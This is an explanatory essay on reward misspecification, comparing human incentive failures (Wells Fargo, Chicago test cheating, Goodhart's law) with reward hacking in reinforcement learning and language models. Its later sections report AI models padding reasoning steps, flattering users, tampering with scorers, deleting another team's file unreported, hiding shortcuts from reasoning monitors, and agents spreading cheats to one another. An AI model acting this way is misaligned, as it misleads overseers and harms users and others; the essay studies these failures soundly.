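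In a second experiment, Lieder and Griffiths left the real payments visible and added stars that had no cash value but counted towards promotions for the player's pilot. When the number of stars combined the payment with the shaping reward, the median result rose from a loss of $0.73 per game to a gain of $0.17 in the game's money. When the stars showed only the shaping reward and players had to add it to the payment themselves, the median was a loss of $0.50, not significantly better than without stars. People may not bother to add the two numbers or may get the sum wrong, whereas a program adds shaping rewards automatically.

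Nobody can calculate the true value of every meal or career the way the computer could for every city. An estimate may be good enough, since the cruder potential helped, but the researchers still had to know that Smithsville mattered.

Players who follow good points may also learn nothing about planning. In *A cognitive tutor for helping people overcome present bias*, Lieder, Callaway and colleagues therefore gave feedback on how people planned instead of on their final choices. Participants had to find a good three-step route and could pay $1 to reveal the reward at any location. They could gain or lose at most $4 on the first step but up to $48 on the last, so it made sense to inspect the last step first. The tutor imposed longer delays for worse clicks and showed which click would have been better.

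At the start, 45% of the people with the tutor used short-sighted strategies, such as inspecting only the first step. By the end, none did. In the control group, which practised without feedback, the share fell from 38% to 9%. On a new five-step task, people trained with the tutor earned $37.40 per round, compared with $27.40 for the control group. In a further experiment, repeated practice with the tutor's feedback worked better than reading about the strategy but no better than watching a video demonstration of it.

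### What is a person's true goal?

The comparison between people and programs works best in these games, where the experimenters set the goal and people agree to pursue it. A simple reinforcement learner can reproduce many of the choices people make, and a badly designed bonus can make both people and programs go round in circles.

Outside the laboratory, people can reject a reward. Someone on a diet may enjoy cake but decide that the pleasure isn't a good enough reason to eat it. They can also change, to some extent, the rewards that will influence them later, by no longer buying cake, asking a friend to check on them, or setting up rewards of their own. The A2C agent in Invest had no way to decide that the score was a poor guide, and only its researchers could have changed the reward.

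A person's goal is also harder to identify than an agent's. When an agent collects coins until time runs out, the designer can say that it should have reached the flag, but nobody has the same authority over a person's diet. Evolution favoured reproductive fitness, yet people who use contraception are not mistaken about their own goals. A person's present desires could also define the goal, but under hyperbolic discounting they change between day 0 and day 10, and it isn't obvious that the earlier plan should count for more than the later choice.

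Some researchers want AI systems to learn and promote human values. People have different kinds of desires and preferences, and if their brains learn by reinforcement, they also have reward functions. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), Patrick Butlin considered the related question of whether an AI system should promote what those reward functions favour. He found some reason to think this would help people live good lives, but also considerable uncertainty, because psychologists have not settled how human reward works or exactly what counts as a reward.

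The food comparison has the same uncertainty. If the human reward function includes only immediate pleasures such as taste, a system that promoted it might serve people more cake than they would want on reflection. If it also includes health, friendship or pride in keeping to a plan, the system might help them eat less. Hall's trial measured calories and weight, so its results can't show which is true. A person who eats cake at every family birthday, knows the cost and would do it again may not be making a mistake.

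## What happens when organisations reward a measure?

In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, which compares American soldiers in two wars as one of its examples. In the Second World War, soldiers went home when their side had won, so wanting to go home gave them a reason to help win. In Vietnam they went home when their tour of duty ended, however the war was going, so they had more reason to stay out of danger until then. Even a perfectly far-sighted soldier would have had that incentive, so the reward was misspecified rather than misleading.

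Kerr also described universities that hope for good teaching but promote people for research. He blamed such mismatches partly on managers' preference for simple numbers and easily visible behaviour. HEPI's *When university metrics backfire* (2026), a study of British academics and their managers, warns that promotion systems may still favour work that is easy to count.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

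Charles Goodhart, a British economist, stated his law the same year at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference. According to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, he later called it a throwaway remark. He was discussing monetary policy. Governments had noticed that the amount of money in circulation moved in step with other parts of the economy, and hoped to steer those parts by controlling the money. Goodhart suggested that any statistical pattern of this kind "will tend to collapse" once the authorities try to use it for control. This can happen without cheating. If the authorities limit one kind of deposit, banks and their customers can switch to a kind the target doesn't cover.

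The psychologist Donald Campbell was more concerned with cheating. His law, also from the 1970s, is that the more an indicator counts in public decisions, the more pressure people are under to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples is the share of crimes that a police force solves. Some burglars caught in the act got lighter sentences if they confessed to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some they had not committed. This made the figures wrong and meant that burglars who confessed to more crimes could receive less punishment.

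The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* quotes the sentence in context, where Strathern argues that exams distinguish less well between students once everyone is expected to do well. Taken literally, the sentence is too strong, because a measure can become less informative as a target and still be useful.

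### Wells Fargo's sales targets

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, wanted its branches to sell more products to existing customers. In early 2012, a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a $250 bonus for the quarter, according to the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned. A banker who averaged about 11 could earn $500, and one who averaged 13 could earn $800.

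These sums are small. A quarter has roughly 63 working days, so going from nine sales a day to 11 took about 126 extra sales, each adding about $2 to the bonus. The bonus was probably not the main reward. The reason employees gave most often for breaking the rules was pressure from managers, and many believed they could lose their jobs if they missed their targets.

Thousands of Wells Fargo employees opened accounts without asking the customer. The bank's own analysis, reported in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2016), found 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit-card applications from May 2011 to July 2015 that customers may not have authorised. The bank had dismissed roughly 5,300 employees for such practices since the start of 2011. A wider review announced by Wells Fargo (2017) covered accounts opened from 2009 to 2016 and raised the total to about 3.5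 million, although some of these were probably genuine.

Wells Fargo's penalties in 2016 came to $185 million: $100 million to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2016), $35 million to another federal bank regulator and $50 million to Los Angeles. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay a further $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations, according to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*. The Federal Reserve (2026) lifted a cap on the bank's assets in 2025 but did not end its enforcement action until March 2026.

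The bank also tried to measure the quality of its sales, by tracking the share of new accounts into which customers paid more than a trivial sum. As the sales goals became harder to meet, this share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. From 2010, district managers could lose some of their incentive pay if the share was too low. But employees faked this measure too, by moving money from a customer's existing account into the new one. The target could also discourage managers from exceeding it. The head of the Arizona region told a district manager to keep branches above the 87.5% guideline, but warned of the "opportunity costs of 100% funded accounts".

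*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which a measure can fail when it becomes a target, and two fit this case. The first is causal. Satisfied customers may open more accounts, but opening more accounts does not make them satisfied, so even an honest sales drive could miss the goal. The second is adversarial, meaning that people manipulate the measure for their own ends.

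The bankers' reward was misspecified. A far-sighted banker might have avoided fraud because it carried a risk of dismissal. But talking a customer into an unneeded second account was much safer and counted just as much towards the target, so even a far-sighted banker had reason to do it.

The answer is different for the bank as a whole, if its goal was long-run profit. By August 2017 its account reviews had led to only about $7 million in refunds of fees and interest, far less than the $3 billion settlement. Higher sales figures may have brought other benefits, such as pleasing investors. But the early gains were misleading for the owners, who would very likely have dropped the targets if they had foreseen the consequences.

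### Changed answers in Chicago's schools

In 1996 Chicago's public school system attached consequences to a multiple-choice test to improve learning. Schools went on probation if too few pupils reached the national norm in reading, and pupils in some grades needed a minimum score to move up. Teachers could raise scores by teaching better, by drilling pupils on likely questions, or by changing pupils' answers before handing in the answer sheets.

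In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for changed answers by searching several years of pupils' answers to individual test questions for two signs of cheating. One was a class whose scores rose sharply one year and fell back the next, whereas gains from real learning should mostly last. The other was a strange pattern of answers, such as the same run of answers on many pupils' sheets, or pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

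Either sign can appear without cheating. A class may have a bad day at the next test, or its pupils may give similar answers because they have just studied the same topic. But honest classes should seldom show both signs. If 5% of classes showed each sign and the two were unrelated, only 0.25% would show both. Jacob and Levitt used the excess of classes with both signs to estimate how common cheating was. They concluded that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year.

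The school system later retested more than a hundred classes under closer supervision, which let them check the method. Scores dropped sharply in the classes suspected of cheating. Classes that had made large gains with ordinary answer patterns mostly kept them, which is good evidence that the method could distinguish cheating from good teaching.

This reward was also misspecified, at least for a teacher who expected not to be caught. Points gained by changing answers tend to disappear at the next year's test, much as an agent loses a potential-based reward when it moves back. But the pupils usually have a different teacher by then, so the loss doesn't affect the teacher who cheated.

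People can also disagree about what the goal was. Campbell described an experiment in Texarkana in which private firms earned money according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The firms taught the pupils answers to questions on the final test. They argued in their defence that the agreed goal was to improve scores on that test.

### Two tasks and one bonus

A test target can do harm even if nobody cheats, because time spent on tested material can't be spent on anything else. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employee divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them, often inaccurately. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results. When working harder on one task makes another more tiring, a bonus for the first draws effort away from the second.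 Employees may do some work without a bonus because they like the job or take pride in it.

An invented example shows how this works. A teacher spends m extra hours a week on tested skills and u extra hours on untested ones, such as curiosity. The school pays a bonus of b per hour of tested teaching, which it infers from the scores. Suppose the teacher chooses m and u to maximise

(3 + b)m + 3u − ½m² − ½u² − ½mu

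The two 3s represent the satisfaction the teacher gets from each task. The subtracted terms represent effort, and the last of these makes each task more tiring the more the teacher does of the other. For bonuses up to 3, the teacher's best choice is m = 2 + 4b/3 and u = 2 − 2b/3. Pupils in this example need both kinds of teaching, so their benefit is m multiplied by u.

| Bonus b | Tested hours | Untested hours | Total hours | Benefit to pupils |
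|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

A weak bonus is better than none because it gets the teacher to work more without cutting too much teaching of untested material. With the strong bonus, the teacher works 50% more than with no bonus, but the pupils don't benefit from the extra work. A head teacher who looked only at hours or test scores would think the strong bonus was a great success.

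The result depends on how the tasks combine. If the benefit were a simple sum, raising the bonus would help whenever an hour of untested teaching was worth less than twice as much as an hour of tested teaching. The strong bonus would then be the best of the four.

Holmström and Milgrom used their model to explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure part of the job. An older explanation is that employees dislike having their income depend on luck, which matters when the measure is noisy. The multitask model can explain fixed wages even when one task is measured very accurately. The same reasoning supports dividing the work so that some people do the measurable tasks and can safely earn bonuses, while others do the rest.

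### When people adopt the score as their aim

The teacher in this example still cares equally about both kinds of teaching and merely responds to the bonus. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that a score can also change what people care about, which he calls *value capture*. A person with rich values that are hard to put into words enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and begins to live by that version. For example, someone might buy a step counter to get healthier and end up caring mainly about steps.

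Value capture is different from gaming. The Wells Fargo employees who moved customers' money around knew they were not helping anyone, whereas a banker whose values had been captured would sincerely think that a customer with eight accounts was better served than one with four. Nguyen mainly worries that institutions design scores to be comparable across many people and places, so the scores leave out what matters in a particular person's life. A person who adopts such a score stops adjusting their values in light of experience.

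There is some experimental evidence for a similar effect in business. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler reported in *Lost in Translation* (2012) that people acting as managers tended to treat a measure of a strategy as the strategy itself when their pay depended on that measure. The tendency was weaker when their pay depended on several measures. But some people pursue a score without mistaking it for the goal. HEPI describes some of the gaming in universities as defensive, done by academics who are trying to survive in a demanding system and presumably still know what they would rather be doing.

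One objection to Nguyen is that people get most of their values from others anyway, and a crude number can be better than the vague intention it replaces. Someone who has meant to get fit for years may start walking only after buying a step counter. Nguyen could answer that a word like "health" leaves room for people to work out what it means for them, while a step count doesn't. That is true, but the walker can still ignore the count when a knee starts to hurt. Nguyen therefore seems right about people who have stopped comparing the score with their original aim, but not about those who still do.

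### Targets that improved the outcome

Some targets have worked well. In the early 2000s the English health service set maximum waiting times for hospital treatment and put managers' jobs at risk if their hospitals missed them. Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which had no equally tough regime, in *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (2010). Waiting times fell in England, and the researchers found no sign that hospitals neglected work that was less closely monitored or that patients left in worse health.

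England also required emergency departments to deal with nearly all patients within four hours. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated that this shortened the wait of affected patients by about 20 minutes and reduced deaths among them by 14%. The target distorted some decisions, leading hospitals to admit more patients than they otherwise would have, but it helped on balance because waiting was dangerous.

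Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan tested a bonus for teachers in rural India (*Incentives Work*, 2012). A pupil photographed the teacher at the start and end of each school day, using a camera with a tamper-proof date and time stamp, and the teacher's pay depended on the number of days attended. Teachers were absent 21% of the time in these schools and 42% of the time in similar schools without the scheme. Pupils' test scores also rose by 0.17 standard deviations.

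Attendance is only a means to learning, like coins that lead towards the flag. But teachers can hardly teach without turning up, and a teacher who stays at home isn't doing any unmeasured teaching that the bonus could displace. The camera also made cheating difficult, whereas teachers in Chicago handled the answer sheets themselves. Waiting times are easier to manipulate than a dated photograph, but patients care about them directly, and people in England widely agreed that they were too long.

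In *Grade inflation*, the economist John Kay advises using different indicators and changing them frequently. This would make it harder to prepare for any one of them, but Wells Fargo's experience suggests that a second indicator adds little protection if the same people can fake both.

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, defend some of the organisations that Kerr criticised. They argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so a reward that seems to conflict with what managers hope for may be sensible. For instance, a university might pay for research and rely on professional pride for good teaching. Under the multitask model, this can work only while the reward for research is weak enough that academics still make time for teaching.

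### Employees know what the rule is for

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, compared rewards with contracts in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because the parties can't foresee everything, writing down every case would cost too much, and a court couldn't verify some conditions. Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons.

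Their example is a worker who carries boxes across a room. If somebody puts a vase in the way, a human worker will walk round it, even if the contract mentions only boxes. The worker knows that the owner wouldn't want it broken, and that a court might make whoever broke it pay. Shared norms and the law fill the gap in the contract. A robot that has learned only from a reward for delivering boxes has neither, so it may go straight through the vase.

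This helps to explain why bad incentives in organisations often do less damage than they could. Even if cheating in Chicago was several times as common as the minimum estimate, most teachers did not tamper with the answer sheets. At Wells Fargo, a manager in Arizona reported that some bankers felt uneasy about opening several accounts for a customer on the same day, and senior regional leaders complained that the goals led staff to sell products that customers neither needed nor used. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises accounting research for treating pay plans as enough to produce the behaviour an employer wants, when companies can also influence it in other ways.

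But people who know the intention behind a rule also know what to hide. The researchers could see the boat in CoastRunners circling its lagoon. At Wells Fargo, according to the Department of Justice, some employees changed customers' contact details so that customers would not find out about the new accounts and the bank could not reach them for satisfaction surveys. The bank's chief executive was slow to question the sales practices, partly because the customer surveys looked good.

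## How does the problem appear in language models trained by reward?

A language model first learns to predict text, which involves no reward. Developers then often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model is the agent, and each step of its answer is an action.

The reward can come from a person who approves or disapproves of the answer, for example by clicking a thumbs-up. Asking people is slow, so developers often train a second model to predict their approval and use its predictions as the reward. In mathematics and programming, the reward can depend on whether the final number is right or the program passes a set of tests. Developers can also reward individual steps of the reasoning.

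Dharna and colleagues argue that training on huge amounts of internet data has not removed the reward failures known from games and can make them worse. Language models sometimes choose greedily, as in the button-pressing tests. But in most of the cases below, the reward was misspecified, so more foresight would not have helped.

### Steps of reasoning as coins

Rewards for reasoning steps are the closest match to Mario's coins, with the right final answer as the flag. As with coins, developers use them because a reward for the final answer alone is sparse and doesn't show which step went wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of a new risk, that a model may learn to write steps that sound plausible but are not valid.

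The step scores usually come from a *process reward model*, which is trained to judge whether each step is correct. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added these scores to the reward for a right answer when they trained a small model on mathematics problems. The model solved 24.9% of the test problems before training and 30.6% after training with a reward for right answers only. When the step scores were added, it solved 11.2% after one pass through the training problems and got worse after that.

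The model had learned to add steps. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern", "Establish formula" and "Solve" without doing any mathematics, and these steps scored above 0.9 out of 1. Later steps were a single word or an emoji and still scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The whole answer earned 146 points, so it must have had well over a hundred steps.

In these experiments, a right answer earned 5 points more than a wrong one, the same as 25 empty steps at 0.2 points each. The reward was misspecified, because even an agent with unlimited foresight would have padded its answers. But that agent would also have solved the problems whenever there was room for both, to earn the extra 5 points, so at least some of the lost accuracy was an additional failure of learning.

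The high scores are probably due partly to how Gao and colleagues labelled the training data for the process reward model. They had a model finish each partial solution eight times, and counted the latest step as correct if at least one attempt reached the right answer. "Understand pattern" passes this test easily because it doesn't prevent the model from reaching the right answer later. The label measures whether success is still within reach, which makes it more like a value than a reward. Adding up such scores rewards the model for staying in a promising position, much as the agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* was rewarded for staying at the top of the ladder.

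### Which ways of combining step scores prevent padding?

Suppose a correct solution has three steps, which score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. The model could pad it with ten empty steps that score 0.2 each, or repeat the first step ten more times. The table shows what each version would earn under different rules, leaving out the reward for the right answer.

| Rule | Solution | With empty steps | With repeated steps |
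|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.4 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Sum minus 0.1 per step | 2.1 | 3.1 | 10.1 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| Clip, with a threshold of 0.7 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sum of logarithms | −0.69 | −16.8 | −1.74 |
| Lowest score | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A penalty per step doesn't discourage extra steps that score more than the penalty. Averaging the step scores removes the incentive to add empty steps but still rewards repeating a good one. *ScalePRM* (2025) found a similar problem in training, where the number of steps rose steadily along with the reward when the average step score made up 40% of the reward and a verdict on the whole solution made up 60%.

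The last four rules never reward these kinds of padding. Gao and colleagues proposed Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero, so good steps earn nothing and bad ones lose points. Delta gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step, and ignores the last step. When these rewards are added up, most terms cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, but the first step's score remains. The model chooses that step, so the guarantee for potentials doesn't apply. With Clip and Delta together, the small model solved 31.4% of the problems, slightly more than it solved when rewarded only for right answers.

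The logarithm rule follows from a formula in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* that rewards each step with the logarithm of its estimated probability of being correct. A probability can't exceed 1, so its logarithm can't exceed zero, and an extra step can't increase the total reward.

Process reward models score each step of an answer. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the reward hacking they cause to adding up those scores. In one example, the steps that discussed the problem scored well, while some of the steps that tried to solve it contained mistakes. Summing the scores reinforced the discussion and discouraged the attempt, so the model learned to discuss problems without solving them. The paper instead judges an answer by its lowest-scoring step, and the steps after that one get neither credit nor blame.

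They compared the two rules on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that averaged 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks before training. With summed scores, training collapsed after about 25 updates, and the average later fell to around 30%. Training with the lowest score raised the average to 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% from rewarding only right answers, and took far fewer updates.

Even so, the model trained on step scores alone began to exploit them after about 270 updates. It replied to mathematics problems with "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing at all. The process reward model gave these replies high scores because it processes text from left to right and can't detect that no solution will follow. In the table's terms, a single remark that scores 0.9 outscores a solution whose worst step scores 0.7.

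Rules that stop a model from padding can therefore encourage it to write too little. Under Clip or the logarithm rule, an empty answer earns zero, which is at least as much as a perfect solution earns. The reward for a right answer has to be what makes a correct solution score higher than an empty one. When Cheng and colleagues also rewarded right answers on a tenth of the problems, the model stopped sending greetings and averaged 53.3%. But in another run with doubled step scores, long and repetitive answers started to pass the correctness check, and training collapsed within five updates.

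Newer methods try to reward only steps that add something. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), a model was rewarded for sentences that agreed with the text it was given, so it learned to write true sentences that contributed nothing. The method now compares each sentence with the most similar earlier one and treats it as redundant if the two are too alike.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) credits a reasoning step only if it raises the model's confidence in the correct answer above its previous peak. Nichol and colleagues rewarded Sonic in the same way, for getting further to the right than before. Repeating a step earns nothing, and the total credit can't exceed the total rise in confidence. The paper's method requires a known correct answer, so it can't score steps on open problems.

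### Approval before the consequences

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in an update. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the influence of the main reward.

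Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.6, while a second reward, based on users' ratings, gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If both rewards count equally, the candid answer scores higher, 1.5 to 1.4. If the ratings count double, the flattering answer scores higher, 2.2 to 2.0, although the main reward has not changed.

The fault was probably in the reward, although the phrase "short-term feedback" suggests a short-sighted agent. A thumbs-up records what a user thinks just after reading an answer. If the answer leads to a bad decision a week later, the rating doesn't change, so even a model with unlimited foresight would have the same reason to flatter. Raising the discount factor would not help unless the later harm also affected the reward.

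OpenAI's pre-release checks had a similar weakness. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but the company released it because users rated it well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users. If those users also judged answers immediately, the tests could easily miss the same harm that the reward missed. At Wells Fargo, good customer surveys had likewise reassured the chief executive.

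One remedy is to ask for approval later. In *RLHS* (2025), a real or simulated user acts on a chatbot's advice, for example by buying a product. A language model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the product meets the user's needs, and the evaluator rates the chatbot after seeing it. Suppose a customer asks whether a tent is waterproof and the shop's listing doesn't say. A confident "yes" may be rated higher than an honest "I don't know" at first, but probably lower once the customer has spent a rainy night in the tent.

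Delayed approval makes the reward include more of what the customer wants, but if the tent stays dry in the simulation, the false answer is still rewarded. MONA instead keeps later outcomes out of the approval, because an exploit can also produce an outcome that looks good. Which method is safer depends on whether the model can more easily mislead the evaluator about the future or manipulate the results.

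### When the reward rises and the work does not improve

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* trained a model to answer questions about charts, with a reward that depended only on the format of the answer. The reward rose 4.7-fold, but accuracy rose only 1.1-fold.

This reward was misspecified because a correctly formatted answer earned the same whether it was right or wrong. An ideal agent could get the full reward without looking at the chart. With rewards that also checked the answer, accuracy improved more than four times as much per unit of extra reward.

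The study also trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. One reward scored only the structure of the reply and strongly favoured refusals. With this reward, a much larger model acting as judge classed 42.6% of the smallest model's replies as reward hacking, which included refusals of harmless questions. Comparing replies with keywords from reference answers lowered the figure to 25.5%. Adding a check for evidence from the image did not lower it further (27.7%). This check also looked for keywords, so a model could pass by mentioning objects without basing its answer on them. Replacing keywords with a judging model worked better on the chart questions.

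*ScalePRM* describes a cruder exploit, in which a model that had failed to solve a problem added a different one that was already solved. The reward model scored the whole text and gave it the maximum score. The researchers attributed this to a lack of rules about answer format, so format rewards can be useful as long as something else checks the content.

### How often do current agents cheat?

Many language models now work as agents that use tools to carry out tasks, which gives them more opportunities to cheat. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

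Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. These are some of the rates:

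| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in these rates mean little because each rate is uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also had a rate of 4.1%, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for this uncertainty to explain.

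Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to find hidden strings of text by exploiting security flaws. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or broke the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried to cheat, at rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. An automated monitor searched for the attempts and may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. The tasks and definitions differ from Gray Swan's, so the two sets of rates are not comparable.

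The foresight test is hard to apply here because these evaluations measure how finished models behave, and the rewards used to train them are mostly unknown. A model may cheat because cheating earned reward during training, or because it misinterpreted what the user wanted.

The comparison with Mario is also less useful for language models. An agent trained only on coins has no other information about what the designer wants. A language model can read the instructions and, like the worker who walks round the vase, knows a lot about what people usually mean by them. All the models in Gray Swan's test had the same opportunities to cheat, but some almost never did, so a loophole in a task doesn't determine what a language model will do.

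### Shortcuts that models hide or copy

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. If a developer penalised every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning, a model could avoid the penalty by taking shortcuts without mentioning them. The penalty would be misspecified if the developer wanted fewer shortcuts. Counting rewards further into the future would not fix this, because leaving shortcuts out of the reasoning would still avoid the penalty.

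The Wells Fargo employees who changed customers' contact details are a closer parallel than the boat in CoastRunners, which circled its lagoon in full view. But those employees knew what they were hiding, whereas such a penalty could make a model less likely to mention shortcuts without giving it any intention to deceive.

Language models can also learn a shortcut by reading about it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' work. When told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Much like a misspecified reward, this instruction let agents succeed with work that only appeared to solve the task.

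Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen a cheat. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

A Mario agent that learns only from its own runs has to discover the coin patch itself, but one language model can pass an exploit on to many others. Faisal reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity test, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. In Vaid's experiments with networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Neither a short horizon nor a different reward explains why seeing a cheat had this effect.

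## How can a reward be designed and checked?

A designer can find some faults in a reward before training anything. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes describing a few runs whose ranking from best to worst nobody would dispute, calculating the return of each, and checking whether the returns rank them the same way. For a self-driving car, for example, arriving safely is better than staying parked, which is better than driving halfway and crashing.

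### Does a crash earn more than staying parked?

"CARLA: An Open Urban Driving Simulator" trained a simulated car with a reward of 1 per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. The car lost 2 for leaving its lane completely and 0.00002 for a total wreck. On a 1 km route, a car that accelerates from rest to 60 km/h, then leaves its lane completely and crashes halfway, earns 500 + 3 − 2, or about 501.

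Another group's reward, for crossing a junction, gave 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second.

| Drive | CARLA reward | Junction reward |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 1003 | 0.8 |
| Stays parked | 0 | −1 |
| Crashes halfway | 501 | −10.1 |

The junction reward ranks the three drives correctly, but the CARLA reward ranks the crash above the parked car. Knox and colleagues could apply this check to nine published driving rewards, and seven ranked the crash above the parked car.

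A second check looks at risk. Suppose a car arrives safely with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. Under the junction reward, driving and staying parked have the same expected return when

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 0.83. Driving therefore beats staying parked even if the car crashes on almost one trip in six. The stricter of the two rewards that passed the first check still favoured driving at a crash rate about 2,000 times the researchers' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States.

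These figures depend on assumed speeds and routes, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less. Another argument for small penalties is practical: a beginner that is heavily penalized for every collision may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can choose the right penalty first, then start training with a smaller one and raise it as the driving improves.

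The risk check changes the picture for Mario too. In the invented level with the clock, a flag reward F above 12 was enough to make finishing the best plan, but that assumed Mario never slips. Suppose he can run straight to the flag for a certain F, or first collect eight coins, which leaves no time to spare. If he then slips, he runs out of time with a return of 8. The two plans are equally good when

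F = p(8 + F) + (1 − p)8, or p = 1 − 8/F

With F = 20, going for the coins has the higher expected return when Mario's chance of still finishing is above 60%. A designer who wants Mario to go for the coins only when that chance is above 99% has to set F at 800.

### What happens when experts design by trial and error?

Most designers work by trial and error, as Sutton and Barto observed. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

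The researchers then watched 30 people design rewards. The participants, mostly PhD students, came from four American universities, and all had used or studied reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to train an agent in Hungry Thirsty, a version of the food-and-water grid that Singh, Lewis and Barto used in 2009. The agent's score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. It becomes hungry as soon as it stops eating, has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and can't eat while thirsty.

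Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They could have used the score itself as the reward (1 for each step without hunger, 0 otherwise), and the available algorithms could have learned from it. But 97% of participants added hints, such as a reward for not being thirsty.

When food and water were in opposite corners, the best policy for 53% of the final rewards did worse on the real score than it should have. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. If the food is nine steps from the water, the best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat, even though each number looks sensible. Even on a lucky trip, the agent earns 0.3 on each of nine steps to the food, 1 on each of about ten steps of eating,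 and −1 on each of nine steps back, an average of 0.13 per step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking averages about 0.17, even if it is thirsty a tenth of the time.

Booth and colleagues trace such mistakes to how people choose the reward values. Designers, too, can confuse reward with return. Of the participants, 83% graded how good each situation seemed, and only 30% mentioned how the rewards would add up over a run.

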